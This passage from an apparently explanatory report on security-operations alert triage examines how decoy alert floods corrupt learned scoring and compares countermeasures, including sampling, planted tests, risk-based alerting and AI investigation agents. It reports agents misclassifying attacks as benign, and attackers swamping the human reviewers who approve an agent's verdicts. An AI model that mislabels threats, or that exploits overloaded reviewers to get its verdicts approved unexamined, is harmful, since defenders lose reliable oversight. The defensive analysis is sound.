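AACT sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed. This weakens link 5, because analysts still see some alerts from low-scoring categories.

Turcotte and colleagues sample the same number of alerts from each category, a method called disproportionate stratified sampling. This matters most during a flood. Suppose a tool closes 10,000 alerts in a week, of which 5,400 come from one flooded category and ten from a rare one. A simple random sample of 100 would contain about 54 alerts from the flooded category and would probably miss the rare one. Sampling equally keeps the flooded category from dominating the sample.

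Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts is better for showing that a category has changed than for catching one attack. If people review one in fifty of a category's closed alerts, they have a 2 percent chance of seeing any given real alert. If an intrusion sets off 20 such alerts, they have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one.

A SOC could recheck its analysts' closures in the same way, but would run into the same limit. In the earlier case of 300 enumeration alerts closed at once, one of which came from an intruder, a reviewer who reopened 30 at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding the real one. Rechecks are more useful for measuring carelessness. By a standard rule of thumb, a reviewer who finds no mistakes in *n* random closures can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, or 1 percent for 300 rechecks. To show that analysts wrongly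 close fewer than one alert in 10,000, about the share of real attacks at NCSA, the reviewer would have to recheck about 30,000 closures and find no mistakes.

Rechecking even a small sample of alerts can take a lot of time. At Sophos, 2,246 categories made up 99.8 percent of the alerts. Rechecking one alert from each, at an assumed five minutes apiece, would take 187 hours. Most SOCs have far fewer categories, but they also have far fewer analysts.

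Sampling, like any check on labels, does little against dilution. It can also miss mislabelled alerts if the reviewers share the habit that caused the mistake. A second reviewer from another team, or from a shift that did not handle the flood, would be a better check than a colleague who closed the same alerts.

Turcotte and colleagues propose weighting closures by analysts' experience and by how many analysts agree, but they haven't tested either idea. To measure agreement, they suggest using entropy, which Liu and Wang applied to Microsoft's incident grades, to calculate how a category's closures are spread among analysts. The entropy is zero if one person closed everything and about 2.6 bits if six people closed equal shares, in which case the record gets more weight.

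Giving less weight to closures that all come from one analyst could help if one tired analyst closed the whole flood. If the model gave those closures a tenth of their normal weight, the 540 decoys would count as 54, and the score would fall to 24/114, or 0.21, instead of 0.04. But if the entire shift had shared the work, the weighting would make the flood count for more. In a small SOC, a single analyst may be on duty each night, and the safeguard would then discount every decision.

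### Planted attacks and recorded times

A SOC could plant harmless test attacks in the categories that analysts have learned to dismiss and check which analysts notice them. This targets link 2, the analysts' own judgement. There is reason to expect some benefit, because in visual-search experiments by Wolfe's group, short bursts of practice with frequent targets partly corrected people's reluctance to report rare ones. But no published trial seems to have measured whether planted attacks keep SOC analysts attentive.

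Simulating attacks in a live environment is technically feasible. Kersten and colleagues replayed ten attacks into the sensors of a working SOC. Uetz and colleagues simulated an intrusion inside a software company's live production network, from the first break-in to the theft of files and the launch of ransomware. The intrusion produced 1,866 of the 15,060 alerts they recorded in a week. They used it to test scoring methods, not the company's analysts.

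Past incidents can supply realistic tests. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) took 129 patterns from the incident response records of Amazon Web Services, where they work, and replayed them in isolated cloud accounts. A language model wrote variations, changing details such as names, regions and timing. Security engineers reviewed every variation and rejected about 15 percent because the sequence of events was unrealistic or left too little evidence. Planting good tests therefore still takes skilled people's time.

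Testing analysts with a few planted attacks also gives only a rough estimate of how often they miss real ones. If they catch ten out of ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A SOC also can't easily plant enough attacks to make real ones feel common. NCSA received almost 14,000 alerts a day, so raising the share of attacks to 1 percent, the lowest level in the laboratory studies, would take about 140 tests a day.

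Planted attacks barely improve the tally. In the example, six tests a month, all investigated, would raise the score after the flood from 0.04 to 0.05. It would take 40 to bring it back to 0.10.

Labels from security tests can also mislead a model. Under Microsoft's playbooks, an authorized mock attack is classified as a benign true positive. That is accurate, but a model trained on the label would learn to dismiss the activity the test imitates. If the SOC records its tests as real attacks, that category of alert looks more dangerous than it is. The safest course is to leave the tests out of the training data, as Turcotte and colleagues did with alerts from Sophos's test and demonstration accounts.

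Investigation times are easier to collect, because the SOC's software can log them automatically. Triage at Sophos usually takes between 1 and 16 minutes. If a category's typical time drops from minutes to seconds, analysts may have stopped reading the alerts, or they may have correctly learned to recognize a harmless pattern. The drop is therefore a reason to recheck that category's closures, but it doesn't prove they were wrong. If managers also used the times to judge staff, analysts could inflate them by leaving alerts open.

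### Scores that ignore past closures

A score that uses no closures breaks link 4 completely. Microsoft's newer incident ranking and risk-based alerting both work this way. Risk-based alerting adds up warning signs about a user or machine and alerts an analyst when the total is high. Experts write the scoring rules, so the software needs no training or labeled alerts. The method emerged in 2018 and spread mainly among Splunk users.

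Until September 2026, the evidence that it worked was mostly anecdotal. One SOC reported that its share of true positives had risen from 7 to 33 percent, and another that it had cut its alerts by 80 percent. Uetz and colleagues then published the first systematic test. They reduced the practitioners' rules to three assumptions about how attacks differ from ordinary activity, added two of their own, and tested all five on eight sets of alerts, one from the software company's live network and seven from simulated networks.

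They measured each method by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen alert from a real attack a higher score than a randomly chosen false alert, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

| Assumption | Mean AUROC | Datasets where it beat chance | What hundreds of repeats of one alert do to the score |
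|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rules matter more | 0.72 | 6 of 8 | Nothing |
| Many alerts on one machine within a minute are suspicious (accumulation) | 0.81 | 7 of 8 | Raise it on the machine that caused them |
| Many different alerts on one machine within an hour are suspicious (variety) | 0.87 | 8 of 8 | Almost nothing |
| Alerts that are rare that day are suspicious (rarity) | 0.48 | 3 of 8 | Lower it for every alert from that rule |
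| Alerts at irregular times are suspicious (aperiodicity) | 0.57 | 5 of 8 | Lower it if the repeats are regular |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 | 8 of 8 | Depends on the machine and the timing |

Uetz and colleagues set the weights for each dataset from the other seven, to avoid tuning the combination to the data used to test it. In the dataset with the smallest share of real alerts, 44 out of 9,186, the combination put 43 of the 44 in the top tenth of the queue. Ranking by severity alone would have put about 29 there.

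Closing a flood of decoy alerts doesn't change these scores, but the decoys themselves do. A burst raises the accumulation score of the machine that caused it, which could move both the decoys and a real alert from that machine up the queue. It also makes the rule's alerts less rare, which lowers the score of a real alert from that rule anywhere in the network. Rarity and aperiodicity have an average weight of 10 percent each, so the decoys could lower a real alert's combined score by at most about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit assumes that the flood doesn't affect the other three scores, which the software scales to average about 0.5.

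The damage would also be short-lived because the longest time window is a day. A flood from last week has no effect, whereas the 30-day tally in the earlier example stays at 0.04 for a month.

Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder could still set off unrelated high-risk alerts as a diversion, but point out that this works just as well without risk-based alerting. They discuss evasion but do not test it.

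The method's main drawback is delay. Its windows include alerts from before and after the one being scored, so the software has to wait half an hour for the variety score and half a day for the rarity score. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75. They call that drop manageable, but it leaves the method barely ahead of ranking by severity.

The method also doesn't use what analysts know about their own network. The provider whose customer sold drop tables could train a closure-based model to recognize the false database alarm that comes with every sale, but risk-based alerting can't be trained this way. The test results may also overstate how well the method works, because four of the eight datasets cover less than two hours each, and in one of those 98 percent of the alerts were real.

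### Agents that investigate every alert

If software investigated every alert, analysts would have no backlog to close in bulk, and link 2 would break. The Hacker News article about phishing floods made roughly this argument for Conifers.ai's product, claiming that it would handle the flood. Software doesn't get tired, but it can still misjudge alerts, and a flood gives it more chances to do so.

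Begimher and colleagues tested Amazon's investigation agent on 794 simulated cloud incidents, 475 of them attacks and 319 false alarms. It caught 97.1 percent of the attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4 percent of the false alarms, treating the other 85 as attacks.

| Type of case | Cases | Attacks caught | False alarms rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force login | 194 | 99.3% | 61.0% |
| Unauthorized access | 298 | 97.3% | 76.8% |
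| Misconfiguration | 175 | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Malicious file execution | 127 | 96.3% | 47.8% |
| All | 794 | 97.1% | 73.4% |

The results for false alarms are slightly inconsistent, because the four types, weighted by the number of cases, give an overall rejection rate of about 69 percent, not 73. The agent did worst on malicious files because it had access only to the log of cloud commands, which does not record what happens inside a machine.

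For comparison, Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts catch 85 to 90 percent of attacks and reject 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. Those figures come from operational records, so the analysts and the agent did not judge the same cases.

At a rejection rate of 73.4 percent, the agent would pass about 144 of the example's 540 decoys to analysts as attacks. The true number could be close to zero or close to 540, because near-identical alerts will probably get near-identical verdicts. The broader problem is that attacks made up 60 percent of the benchmark but are rare in practice. In a queue of 10,000 alerts with one real attack, the same agent would probably catch the attack but also raise about 2,700 false alarms.

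Smaller models can fail in ways that directly affect the labels. Liu and Wang studied open models that organizations can run on their own hardware, which matters to those that cannot send their logs to an outside company. In a simulated environment, Llama-3.1-8B never reached a verdict. It requested more evidence in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when its input put the probability of the leading explanation above 99.9 percent. Qwen2.5-7B usually reached its query limit before giving a verdict.

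A model that never reaches a verdict leaves alerts in the backlog but creates no false labels. Larger models did reach verdicts, but these were often wrong. When the models chose their own queries and had no running list of possible causes, Qwen2.5-32B marked 25 percent of the incidents that needed action as benign, and Qwen2.5-72B marked 37 percent. If a SOC stored those verdicts as dispositions, it would have mislabelled attacks even without an alert flood or analyst fatigue.

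HESP, Liu and Wang's system, moves much of the procedure from the language model to separate software, which keeps the list of possible causes, picks the most informative query, and accepts a verdict only if current evidence supports it. In one study of 216 investigations, none of the verdicts named the wrong cause. In another, the separate software solved 91.7 percent of cases without a language model. But the environment was small and predictable, with 24 tasks, and Liu and Wang did not test the system against attackers who tamper with the evidence.

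Investigating every alert also takes computing time, which an attacker can drive up. WARDEN's full investigations took three to five minutes each, so 540 decoys would take it 27 to 45 hours one at a time. HESP ran 1,800 simulated investigations in 28 minutes on one graphics processor, but its queries went to a mock-up of a log store. Risk-based alerting scored 413 alerts a second on one thread of a desktop computer, so it would score the 540 in under two seconds. A SOC could therefore score every alert quickly and use the agent only for those that rank high or don't fit a known group, though the alerts the agent skipped would again depend on the score.

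People still have to check the agents. HESP passes every verdict to a human analyst, and someone would also have had to review the 85 false alarms in the Amazon test. MITRE's ATLAS already describes attackers swamping the people who approve an agent's actions. A reviewer whose agent is nearly always right will seldom see a mistake, and people in the prevalence experiments missed the most when what they were looking for was rare. If the reviewer then approves 540 verdicts with one click, the SOC has again stored hundreds of labels that no person examined, and it should mark them as unexamined.
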